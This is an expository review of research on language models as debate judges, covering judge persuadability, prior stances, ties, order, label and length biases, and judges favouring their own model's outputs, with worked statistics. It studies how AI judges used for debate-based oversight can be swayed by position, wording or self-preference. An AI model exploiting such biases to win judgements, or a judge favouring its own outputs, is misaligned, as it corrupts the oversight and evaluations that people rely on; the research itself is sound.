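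A judge's persuadability by a pair of advocates is defined as |m₁ − m₂|/2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests between them. It is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate's win rate ranged from about 58% to 70% across judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large allowance for reasoning, was near the bottom at 60%. A judge would produce that rate if it followed the stronger advocate in a fifth of cases and split the rest evenly. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

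A judge with a low figure may not have firm opinions. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge may seem hard to persuade because it relies on its own analysis, or because it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones and decides at random or by the order they come in. The 63% came from GPT-5 nano, a small model, with its reasoning set to the minimum, so it is at least as likely that the model could not tell good arguments from bad as that it had firm opinions.

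### Debaters who argue against their own stance

Debaters also have prior stances, and the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues mainly studied these. Before each consultancy and each sequential debate, the researchers asked a model which stance it wanted to defend and described the judge to it as someone likely to reject its prior stance. In a sequential debate, the second debater can read and answer the first one's latest speech. In one example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

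All four models often switched to the side that the judge described in the prompt would like, although the real judge had no such persona. When the prompt contained no description, they seldom abandoned their prior stance. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often before a consultancy, where they would have no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more often before a debate.

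Every debater model had a higher Elo rating when it argued for its own prior stance than when it argued against it. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4's overall rating was 6.0 and o3's was 107.6, but their ratings were almost the same when each argued for its own stance. Most of the gap came from debates in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to argue for a stance it did not share.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the 2018 proposal's claim about lying and refuting lies, if lying means arguing for something you believe to be false. But the judge's own opinion may explain some of the effect. The four debaters seem to have shared many of their priors, since the researchers could sort the questions by the moral norm that the models had put first. In one scenario, a personal trainer must decide whether to exaggerate his certifications when a client asks about them. If the debaters and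 the judge all think he should tell the truth, whoever argues for honesty will tend to win. Debaters will then win more often when they argue for their own stance, even if sincerity doesn't improve their speeches. A comparison limited to questions on which two debaters had opposite priors would be more convincing, because each would be arguing for its own stance in the same debate.

The description of the judge is another possible cause. The prompts for the opening speeches included it, so a debater arguing against its own stance may have written for a vindictive reader who already agreed with the side it was arguing. Such a speech could easily fail to persuade a judge who had been told to be objective.

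In the same experiment, Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments on the same question, both written by the same model, one for that model's prior stance and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the writer's stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, a result Carro and colleagues call paradoxical. They suggest that arguing for something one doesn't believe takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as studies of human liars have found, but they doubt how far the comparison with people extends.

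A weak position can need a more elaborate defence and still lose, so there may be no paradox. If GPT-5-chat's ratings are accurate, clarity and evidence did not decide Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, and something about the stances themselves probably did. That could be their actual merits or the judge's opinion of them. The ratings came from a single model, no human raters checked them, and each speech was rated outside the context of its debate.

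### How often the same stance wins

Carro and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge each question many times, with different debaters and arguments, and it usually chose the same stance. The rates of agreement were 77.7% in consultancy, 85.9% in sequential debate and 84.5% in simultaneous debate. From this consistency, they infer that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts and that the debaters and style of argument had only a minimal effect.

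These percentages need a baseline. They appear to be majority shares, meaning the share of verdicts that went to whichever stance won more often on that question. Carro and colleagues describe 50% as minimal consistency, which is the lowest value a majority share can have. A majority share is above 50% even for a judge that tosses a coin, because the tosses rarely split evenly. For an even number of verdicts n, its expected value is

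½ + C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n verdicts. With eight verdicts, this is ½ + 70/512, or about 64%.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Observed agreement | Expected from coin tosses | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% | 39% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% | 64% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% | 63% |

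The judge was clearly more consistent than a coin toss in all three formats. But 77.7% is less impressive than it looks, and the small difference between the two debate formats disappears once we allow for chance. The 24 verdicts in simultaneous debate were also not independent, because the judge read each of 12 transcripts in two orders. A judge that tossed a coin for each transcript and gave the same verdict both times would have an expected consistency of 61%.

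In the consultancy sessions, each of the four consultants argued each stance once, so a judge that always believed the consultant would have split its verdicts evenly. On average, the more successful stance won 6.2 of the eight sessions, although consultants argued for it in only four. Claude 3.5 Haiku must therefore have rejected the consultant's stance in at least 28% of sessions, even though no opponent argued against it. Some other judges are easier to sway. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B became more accurate when a consultant persuaded them of the right answer and much less accurate when it persuaded them of the wrong one.

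The consistency is real, but the judge's opinion is only one possible cause. Another is that one side had the better case. At least two of the scenarios were hardly dilemmas: the bribery scenario and one about whether to mock a shopper's height to amuse your friends. A judge with no opinion but some ability to follow an argument would give most debates on such questions to the same side. The claim that debaters had only a minimal effect is also hard to reconcile with o3's 80% win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

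Carro and colleagues did not measure Claude 3.5 Haiku's prior stances, but they suggest that future work should measure the judge's priors. They did so in a later experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which asked judges for an answer and a confidence level before and after the debate. The questions concerned unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and had correct answers.

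Most of the larger models changed little. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time before the debates and 96.0% afterwards. Any changed answer must have been wrong either before or after the debate, so the model changed its answer in at most 11% of debates. For GPT-5.2, which went from 84.9% to 90.4%, the limit is about 25%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so the debates changed at least 16% of their answers. People who were less confident at the start seemed to gain slightly more, but this could also be due to chance.

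So a recent model's answer before a debate predicts its verdict well, at least on questions like these. But the models were usually right to begin with, and the correct side probably also had the better case, so the verdicts could reflect the judge's prior opinion or the strength of the case. Measuring the prior opinion is necessary, but it does not separate these two explanations. Randomly assigning advocates, as in the legal experiment, isolates the effect of the advocate's skill, but if one party keeps winning whoever represents it, either explanation is still possible.

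A better control would keep the debates the same and change the judge's prior stance. Suppose one model favours the car ban when asked without a debate, another opposes it, and both then read the same 50 debates. If each model gives most of the wins to the side it already favoured, their priors are probably determining the verdicts. If both give most of the wins to the ban's opponent, that side probably had the better case. The models should have similar ability, and the test would need many questions, with each model starting on the less popular side of some of them. The 2026 experiment came close to this. Claude Sonnet 4 received instructions to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic, and after the debates it was right 93% of the time with the true belief and 8% with the false one. However, a model may be less likely to give up a belief it was instructed to hold than an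 opinion of its own.

### Whether a judge should declare a tie

Even a judge with no prior stance has to decide how to handle a question that divides people. Radharapu and colleagues think that a model should be able to stay neutral on the questions in their benchmark. When verdicts serve as a training reward, a judge that always picks a side trains the other model to favour that side. If 45% of a city's residents oppose the car ban and the judge rewards every argument in its favour, the trained model will learn nothing from those residents' views. Users would also have no warning, because the same model gives balanced answers when they ask about the ban directly, which Radharapu and colleagues call "a facade of neutrality".

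They also qualify their own test, writing that disagreement alone is not enough reason for a model to be neutral. For example, countries differ on whether drinking alcohol is legal, and a developer may want a model to take a definite position in each country. They also accept that people can disagree about whether a question is open. Their benchmark includes "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?", and many historians and many believers would reject a tie on that question, for opposite reasons.

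The selection of questions also makes ties look better than they are. If researchers count a tie as half a vote for each side, a judge that always declares a tie does as well as the coin-tossing judge did. On questions where no more than 70% of people take the same side, its divergence from the human split is at most about 0.03 bits. On a 70–30 question, a tie also overstates support for the minority view.

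In some settings a tie is useless. A court has to decide who wins, even in cases that divided the appeal judges. Suttle and Lillis argue that such a decision should be responsive to the parties' arguments without being determined by them. They say a legal judge needs views of its own, because the law often leaves more than one answer defensible and we appoint judges for their good judgement. They distinguish this role from a debate judge's, which is to assess only the arguments.

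That distinction seems to settle much of the disagreement about ties. When a prompt asks who argued better, a divided public is no reason to expect a tie, since one side may have argued badly. When it asks which stance is right, a judge should be able to answer with a tie if it finds the considerations evenly balanced. Carro and colleagues used a single forced choice. Two separate questions, each with a neutral option, would let a judge report that the ban's opponent won the debate and that it still regards the ban as an open question.

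## Order of speeches, labels and length

A judge with no opinion on the car ban could still pick the wrong winner because of how the debate is presented. Suppose the ban's advocate is labelled Debater A, appears first in the prompt and speaks first in every round, while the opponent speaks last and writes twice as much. If the advocate wins, the judge may have favoured the side that came first, or the letter A. If the opponent wins, the judge may have given too much weight to the final speech or to length.

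Researchers use "position bias" and "order bias" inconsistently for the effects of print order, speaking order and sometimes labels, though these effects are not all necessarily mistakes. An argument is no better for appearing at the top of the page or coming from "Debater A", so any effect of print order or labels is an error. But speaking last or writing more can improve a case, so a verdict for the last speaker or the longer speech may be correct. A researcher who calls such a verdict biased has to show that the advantage was larger than it should have been.

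### The swap test

The usual test for print order is to show the judge each debate twice, once with the advocate's speeches first and once with the opponent's first. Suppose a judge reads 100 debates in both orders, with these results:

| Result of the two readings | Debates | Verdicts for the first slot | Verdicts for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same side wins both times | 60 | 60 | 60 |
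| The first slot wins both times | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| The second slot wins both times | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 80 |

The first slot wins 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60%, which suggests a mild preference for that slot. The verdict changes with the order in 40 of the 100 debates, a flip rate of 40%, so those debates have no stable winner. We need both figures because the first slot's share of wins can hide these flips. If the 40 debates had split evenly between the slots, the first slot would have won exactly half of the verdicts, and the flip rate would still have been 40%.

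Neither figure shows by itself how much is due to chance. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have a flip rate of about 50% and no preference for either slot. McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean one way by comparing the two kinds of flip:

χ² = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

A judge with no preference for either slot would produce a test statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this judge very probably favours the first slot. The ten flips in each direction that cancel out could be random variation.

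The effect on a debater's score can be large. Suppose the ban's advocate won 45 of the 60 stable debates. A researcher who judged each debate once and always printed the advocate's speeches first would record 75 wins for the advocate (45 + 30). Always printing them second would reduce that to 55 (45 + 10), with the same judge and the same speeches.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this kind of test in a procedure called CALM, which covers 12 biases. CALM changes something that should not affect the verdict, asks for the verdict again, and reports the share of verdicts that stay the same, called the robustness rate. The judge in the example has a robustness rate of 60%. CALM's position test uses 439 pairs of answers from datasets for training models on preferences, not debates. Ye and colleagues tested six models and concluded that some judged quite fairly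 but that significant biases remained in certain tasks.

### When the last speaker deserves to win

The swap test works for simultaneous debates. In a sequential debate, swapping the speeches would put replies above the speeches they answer and muddle the transcript, so researchers have to rerun the debate to change the speaking order. As *When Order Matters* (2026) explains, the debaters will then write different speeches because each speech responds to the ones before it. That study measures the total effect of speaking order, including any real improvement in the speeches, by comparing debates in mirrored orders with the models, questions and rules held fixed.

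There is good reason to expect debaters to do better when they speak last, because the other side cannot reply. In the last speech on the car ban, the opponent might point out that hospital cleaners start work before the first bus. The advocate may have had a good answer, such as permits for night workers, but has no turn left to give it. A judge assessing the arguments in the transcript should count the point as unanswered, so the opponent has earned some advantage. Carro and colleagues' sequential debates also favoured the second debater, possibly for the same reason.

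If the prompt asks which stance is right, the judge should consider how the advocate could have replied to a point the opponent made that went unanswered. Crediting the opponent with that point because it went unanswered would be a mistake, though one the debate format helped cause.

Replacing the final speech with one that only repeats the speaker's earlier points could isolate a judge's bias toward the last speaker. If that speaker still won more often than when the debate stopped one speech earlier, the judge would be rewarding the speech's position or its extra words. Placing a repetitive speech of the same length in an earlier round could distinguish between these explanations.

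### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as debate judges

The most detailed measurements on real debates used models that are now old. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge debates from debate.org. The debates had three to five rounds, and the researchers kept only those in which one side led by more than two audience votes for making the more convincing arguments. With the labels that worked best for each model, GPT-3.5 matched the audience in 82% of debates and GPT-4 in 86%. Both figures are far above the 60.50% that Rescala and colleagues found for GPT-4 on debates from the same site, probably in large part because Liu and colleagues left out close votes and did not allow ties.

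On this site, the last speaker tended to win, and always picking the last speaker would have matched the audience in 67.5% of debates. This may be partly because of how the debates began. In the example that the paper reprints, the first speaker thanks "whoever accepts this challenge". Users who could choose which challenges to accept may have chosen weak opponents, and they would usually have spoken last.

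Liu and colleagues built a balanced sample of 1,300 debates in which the audience's winner had spoken last exactly half of the time. GPT-3.5 still chose the last speaker in 63% to 67% of its verdicts, depending on the labels, while GPT-4 did so in 53% to 55%.

Balancing the sample doesn't completely remove the problem. The last speaker usually won on the site, so the balanced sample has a larger share of debates that the last speaker lost than the site does. If the audience was wrong in some of those debates, a judge that assessed the arguments correctly would pick the last speaker more than half of the time. This could explain much of GPT-4's small excess of picks for the last speaker, but it is a less convincing explanation for GPT-3.5, whose excess was several times larger on the same debates.

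Labels give a cleaner test, because they should have no effect at all. The researchers exchanged the labels of the two sides and counted the debates in which the winner changed:

| Judge | Labels | Debates in which the winner changed | Changes in which one label won both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | A and B | 237 | B in 178 |
| GPT-3.5 | P and C | 265 | P in 166 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 and −1 | 589 | −1 in 556 |
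| GPT-4 | A and B | 40 | B in 36 |
| GPT-4 | P and C | 140 | C in 134 |
| GPT-4 | 1 and −1 | 177 | −1 in 166 |

Swapping the labels 1 and −1 changed GPT-3.5's verdict in about 45% of debates, nearly always in favour of the side labelled −1. GPT-4 was much steadier with A and B, but swapping them still changed its verdict in about 3% of debates. The models had opposite preferences between P and C, so labels that suit one judge may not suit another. GPT-3.5 showed little preference between M and N, which are neighbours in the alphabet but rarely stand for first and second. The researchers infer that the preference for B over A comes from how people normally use those letters.

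These label tests also shuffled the order in which the closing question listed the two labels, which may have caused some of the changes. Liu and colleagues call the effect of that listing order "positional bias", although it is unrelated to who spoke first. Both models favoured the label listed second. An earlier study of other material found that GPT-4 favoured the first position, so the direction of the effect depends on the task or the prompt as well as the model.

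The study also had the judges name the loser instead of the winner. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 82% to 38%. Accuracy that far below 50% suggests that GPT-3.5 often named the side it thought had won.

In a pilot test of a common remedy for bias, GPT-3.5 had to explain its evaluation before naming a winner, and its verdicts moved towards the side in favour of the motion. The question always listed that side first, so the change offset the model's preference for the second label. The researchers suspect that the explanation added a new bias in the opposite direction rather than removing the old one, but they left this for later work to settle. If they are right, the two biases would add up in a debate where the side in favour had the second label.

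### Confident reversals

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also found strong biases in their model judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They tested debate on questions with an answer key, about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Zheng and colleagues (2023) had already found strong biases in model judges in their work on MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots.

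Khan and colleagues had each debate judged twice, the second time with the debaters' labels (A and B) and their speaking order in each round swapped. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy depended most on the order, and GPT-4-Turbo's much less. A base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions, chose A every time in their confidence test.

GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average about debates in which its verdict changed with the order, as the researchers expected. They had also expected it to give each answer a probability near 0.5 in those debates, but it remained more than 98% confident in 25% of cases, apparently meaning a quarter of the reversals. Judging each debate once and discarding the low-confidence verdicts would therefore have left many that depended on the order.

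This swap changes the label and the print order together, so it can't show which one the judge was responding to. Separating them takes four readings of each debate, with a given advocate appearing first as A, first as B, second as A and second as B. If the final question also lists the labels, listing them in both orders doubles the number of readings to eight.

### Longer arguments

One way Khan and colleagues tried to improve their debaters was to have a second model criticise each argument before the debater revised it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the criticism or the added length had helped.

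They then ran a tournament with six debaters, using Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, each instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Each pair that met debated 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Elo ratings rose clearly with the word count. The researchers interpreted this as verbosity bias, a preference for longer arguments beyond what their content justifies.

The tournament alone doesn't establish that much. Some of the higher rating may have been deserved, because a debater with 300 words can quote more of a story than one with 100, and this judge had not read the story and relied on the quotations. On the car ban, an extra 200 words might add a comparison with another city or only repeat that clean air is important, and the ratings would not show which.

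CALM tries to change an answer's length without changing its content. For each of 500 mathematics or science questions, GPT-4o lengthens one of two answers, under instructions not to go beyond what the original covered, and the judge compares the pair again. The longer answer is no more correct than before, so a verdict that changes in its favour is hard to defend.

The same method would be harder to use for speeches about values. A longer version might explain the point about hospital cleaners more clearly without adding a new argument, and a debate judge could reasonably give credit for that. Researchers would need people to check that the longer speech was not also better.

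Comparing model judges with human judges is another way to estimate how much of the preference for length is excessive. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares models' spoken replies in conversation, model judges favoured longer replies by 17.3% and human judges by 12.9%, so most of the preference was common to both. The longer replies may have been better on average, or people may have the same bias, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

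On the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the reply in the top position by 4.74%, while human judges slightly disfavored it (−1.76%). Gemini's preference is much smaller than the effects in the older debate studies, but judging replies in conversation is a different task, and these percentages are not flip rates.

Length and position can also affect how accurately a model assesses an argument, without biasing it towards either side. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of all the arguments in debates from the website Debatepedia with those of a formal method, which calculates an argument's strength from the arguments that support or attack it. With plain instructions, the models did best on short arguments and struggled with long ones. Their accuracy also varied with how early in the debate an argument appeared, perhaps because later arguments came with more context.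 Combining worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced both problems.

This result is compatible with the findings on verbosity, because a judge may follow a long speech less accurately and still be more impressed by it. Such a judge would be more likely to miss a flaw in the longer of two speeches, which would increase any advantage that speech already had.

### Speaking order and human judges

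People may also be sensitive to order, and in one recent study they favoured the first speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate between language models about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Readers were right 63% of the time when the correct debater spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second.

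In most of these debates, the researchers had changed one side's style of argument. In the unaltered debates, which 72 people read, the gap was larger, at 75% against 32%. The second speaker had the last word in every debate, but having the last word may have been less valuable because the speaker could not use it to introduce new evidence.

The design makes these figures hard to interpret. The study used only four stories, each in a single order. The debater accusing the actual culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which balances the order but doesn't make the two pairs equally difficult. Judging by the questionnaire and the readers' comments, that debater spoke first in "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and "The Diamond Necklace". Among readers who explained their choice, 72% were right about the first story and 66% about the second, compared with 51% and 29% for the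 two stories in which that debater spoke second.

Each of the four stories was shown in only one order, with the culprit's accuser first in two of them, so comparing the orders also means comparing two pairs of stories. If order had no effect and two stories were easier, chance would put the culprit's accuser first in both of those one time in six, since there are six ways to choose two stories from four. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, but that calculation treats the 369 answers as independent and ignores differences between the stories. The gap could reflect an effect of order, but showing each story in both orders would test this much better.

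Other evidence about people is mixed. Khan and colleagues found little effect when they swapped the two sides' positions for human judges, but in their debates neither side could reply to the other within a round. On debate.org, audiences usually voted for the last speaker, although the choice of opponents may explain this. It is too early to say that people favour the first speaker, or that a model judge with an order effect is worse than a human one.

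### What the usual corrections leave

Order-swapping prevents a debater from gaining a systematic advantage from print order, because each side spends half of the readings in the favoured slot. It doesn't show who should have won the debates in which the verdict changed. In the earlier example, the ban's advocate won 75% of the stable debates. Averaging both readings of all 100 debates lowers the advocate's win rate to 65%, because each of the 40 unstable debates counts as half a win. Reporting only the stable debates avoids these half wins but leaves out the close debates, which are probably the hardest to judge.

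The speeches must also still make sense after a label swap. An opponent's speech that says "as Debater A claimed" will refer to the wrong side once the labels change. Khan and colleagues prevented this by keeping the letters and the opponent's name out of the debaters' prompts.

Word limits reduce the advantage of length but don't remove it. Khan and colleagues asked their debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments with fewer than 70 or more than 150, so one side could still write twice as much as the other. They allowed this range because models often missed the target, and Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. A limit can also favour the position that is easier to state. "Ban cars and children will breathe cleaner air" makes a complete argument in eight words, while arguing for exemptions for plumbers, night workers and disabled drivers takes more words.

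Simultaneous speeches prevent either debater from having the last word alone. They also make the swap test possible, because the speeches within a round can appear in either order. But neither debater can answer the other's final speech, so both can end with a claim that the other would have refuted. A debater also has to wait until the next round to answer a new point, which leaves less room for direct replies in a debate of only three rounds.

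Even with all of these corrections, the judge could still favour a confident tone or a familiar writing style, because a debater usually keeps the same tone and style when its speaking slot, label or word limit changes.

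## Preference for arguments the judge's own model wrote

A familiar style is most likely to help a debater that runs on the same model as the judge. If GPT-4o judges debates on the car ban and is also one of the debaters, it shows self-preference when it favours that debater's speeches more than their quality justifies. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses "self" to mean only that the same model wrote and judged the text, whether or not it can recognise its own writing.

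A high win rate for the judge's own model is weak evidence of self-preference. GPT-4o may argue better than its opponents, the judge may like a style that GPT-4o shares with other models, or the judge and the debater may have the same opinion of cars.

### Better arguments and familiar prose

If a debater really argues better, judges that run on other models should usually favour it too. Researchers can therefore keep the text fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much this matters. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers to 194 prompts, most of them open-ended. No judge rated its own answers, so the study measures preference for a model's family. The support that judge family j gives to answers from family c is

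P(j, c) = ½ + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the general strength of family c's answers and γ_jc is any extra support from that particular judge. The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three. This gives 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), which counts good answers as bias. By that test, Qwen favoured its own family by 16.0 percentage points and Yi did not favour its own at all. Comparing all four judges on the same family's answers leaves only 4/3 × γ_ff. By this second test, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and the average for the four families was 6.7.

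A judge's preference for familiar prose is hard to separate from a preference for its own model's writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that judges favour text they would have been likely to write themselves, even when nobody tells them who wrote it. Awuni and colleagues measured this likelihood directly and found that, on average, judges gave words in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave words in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the judges' preference for their own family's answers by 61%, although the researchers do not claim to have shown that familiarity caused the preference.

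A judge that scores familiar prose higher would also favour a different model that wrote in the same way. This is just as unfair to the opponent, and hiding the author's name would not prevent it.

### When judge and debater share an opinion

On questions of value, a shared opinion can look exactly like self-preference. Suppose a judge gives 70% of debates on the car ban to the side in favour, whoever argues it. Its own model argues for the ban in 80% of those debates and against it in the other 20%. That model will win

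0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

or 62% of the debates, although authorship had no effect on any verdict. In general, if the judge favours a stance in a share p of debates, and its own model argues that stance in a share q of them, the model's win rate will exceed 50% by (2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2. The excess disappears when q is one half.

An imbalance like this can easily arise when models choose their own sides, because two copies of one model usually start with the same stance and tend to keep it.

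Researchers have to balance the stances each model argues within each question, not just overall. Suppose a model argues "yes" on 50 questions and "no" on another 50, but always takes the side that the judge favours 70% of the time. It will win 70% of its debates despite the even split.

### Crossing authorship with stance

The remedy is for every model to argue both stances on every question against every opponent. Several judges, including the debaters' own models, then evaluate the same transcripts. The invented example below shows Model X's win rates against Model Y in debates on the car ban.

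| Judge | X argues for the ban | X argues against the ban | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 83% | 43% | 63% |
| An outside model | 45% | 65% | 55% |

Judge X favours the car ban and gives that side 70% of the debates, while the outside judge gives it 40%. Because Model X argues each stance equally often, these opinions cancel out in the averages. Model X wins 55% of its debates before the outside judge, so it probably argues slightly better than Model Y. It wins 63% before Judge X, and the 8-point difference is the estimate of self-preference. If Model X had argued for the ban in 80% of the debates, it would have won 75% before Judge X and 49% before the outside judge. Most of that 26-point gap would have come from the judges' different opinions about cars.

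This calculation assumes that the effects add up, which fails when win rates approach 0% or 100%. The design also cannot remove every shared opinion. Model X might emphasize public health on both sides, citing clean air on one and nurses who drive to night shifts on the other. A judge with the same emphasis would rate both speeches highly. The estimate still includes any preference for familiar prose.

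### The dispute over size

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles, an open-ended task. In one test they chose the better of two summaries, and in another they identified their own. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90%. Across the trained models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

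They had no independent verdict on which summaries were better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three outside models to provide one, and measured bias as how much more often the judge picked its own answers than the outside models did. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers to general instructions with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it picked its own 52.3% of the time. The outside models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the outside models did.

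A judge with no self-preference could still produce a gap that large. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of contests, and the same model judges those contests by choosing between the two answers at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control group to deal with this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer. For each one they found an answer by another model that was also wrong or worse than the same reference. The judge compared each of the two bad answers with the reference, and the researchers calculated

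self-preference = P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks the other model's bad answer)

On general instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own bad answers 49.8% of the time and other models' bad answers 50.0% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way and concluded that the judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. The remaining bias can still be substantial, because the percentage is a share of all the occasions on which judges picked their own bad answers, and a judge choosing at random would pick them half of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-14B picked its own wrong answers 60.0% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 47% of the time. The control removes 78.5% of the original figure but leaves a preference of 12.9 percentage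 points, which could decide many close contests.

The 89.6% also appears to be a simple average of the reductions in separate experiments. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' bad answers over its own. These offset smaller reductions in experiments where much more of the effect remained.

The amount of self-preference that remains depends on the task. Among tasks with verifiable answers, the average reduction in self-preference was 98.8% in mathematics, but seven of the 11 models tested on MMLU still showed a statistically significant self-preference. In tasks where a panel of models decided which answer was better, the reductions were 82.6% for translation, 79.2% for general instructions and 67.6% for truthfulness. The larger Qwen models showed some of the clearest remaining self-preference.

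No self-preference remained for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own. However, another OpenAI model, GPT-5, determined which summaries were inferior, so these results depend on its judgement.

To apply this control to the car ban, someone would have to decide which speeches were worse, and readers' opinions of cars could affect that decision. Researchers could use votes from a group evenly divided on the ban. They would also need to compare speeches that took the same side, such as a losing speech for the ban by the judge's own model and a losing speech for the ban by another model.

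### Rubrics and rankings

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether 12 judges still favoured their own outputs when scoring against a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Using outputs that failed a criterion, they divided how often a judge passed its own outputs by how often it passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

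Two of their tasks had verifiable criteria. For simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. For computer code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, and it remained high when the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, except in the easiest group. However, GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, and a high ratio can come from rare mistakes. In the same study, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they used a rubric, which is a concern for pairwise debate judging.

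The researchers' third task, conversations about health, included subjective criteria such as tone. They used a majority vote of five models as the standard. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma-4B by nearly 11. The two Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than answers from unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

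More recent models show a larger effect when they rank whole answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed the same answer. This gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference.

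Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but they already ranked those answers about second on average, so the gap could hardly have been larger. It ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, which is not strong evidence of self-preference because the other judges also usually put that answer first.

These medical results hold the quality of the text fixed, but judges may still prefer their own model's answers because they share its opinions. If GPT-5.6 Sol's answer recommends one drug as the best first treatment, a GPT-5.6 Sol judge will probably agree. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so we can't yet tell whether the models' own judges or the outside judges were closer to medical opinion.

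### Labels that name the author

A judge may also respond to what the prompt tells it about authorship. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To avoid a recognisable writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences. The judges then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, an open-ended task with no answer key.

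Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the researchers found a remaining preference of 0.18 points across all ten judges, but only 0.003 without the two that gave nearly everything the same scores.

In a second experiment, the prompt described each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false, so the researchers could separate the effect of the claimed author from that of the real one. The "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, while real authorship made almost no difference (0.02 points). Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as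 its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. When the same ten models judged research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility.

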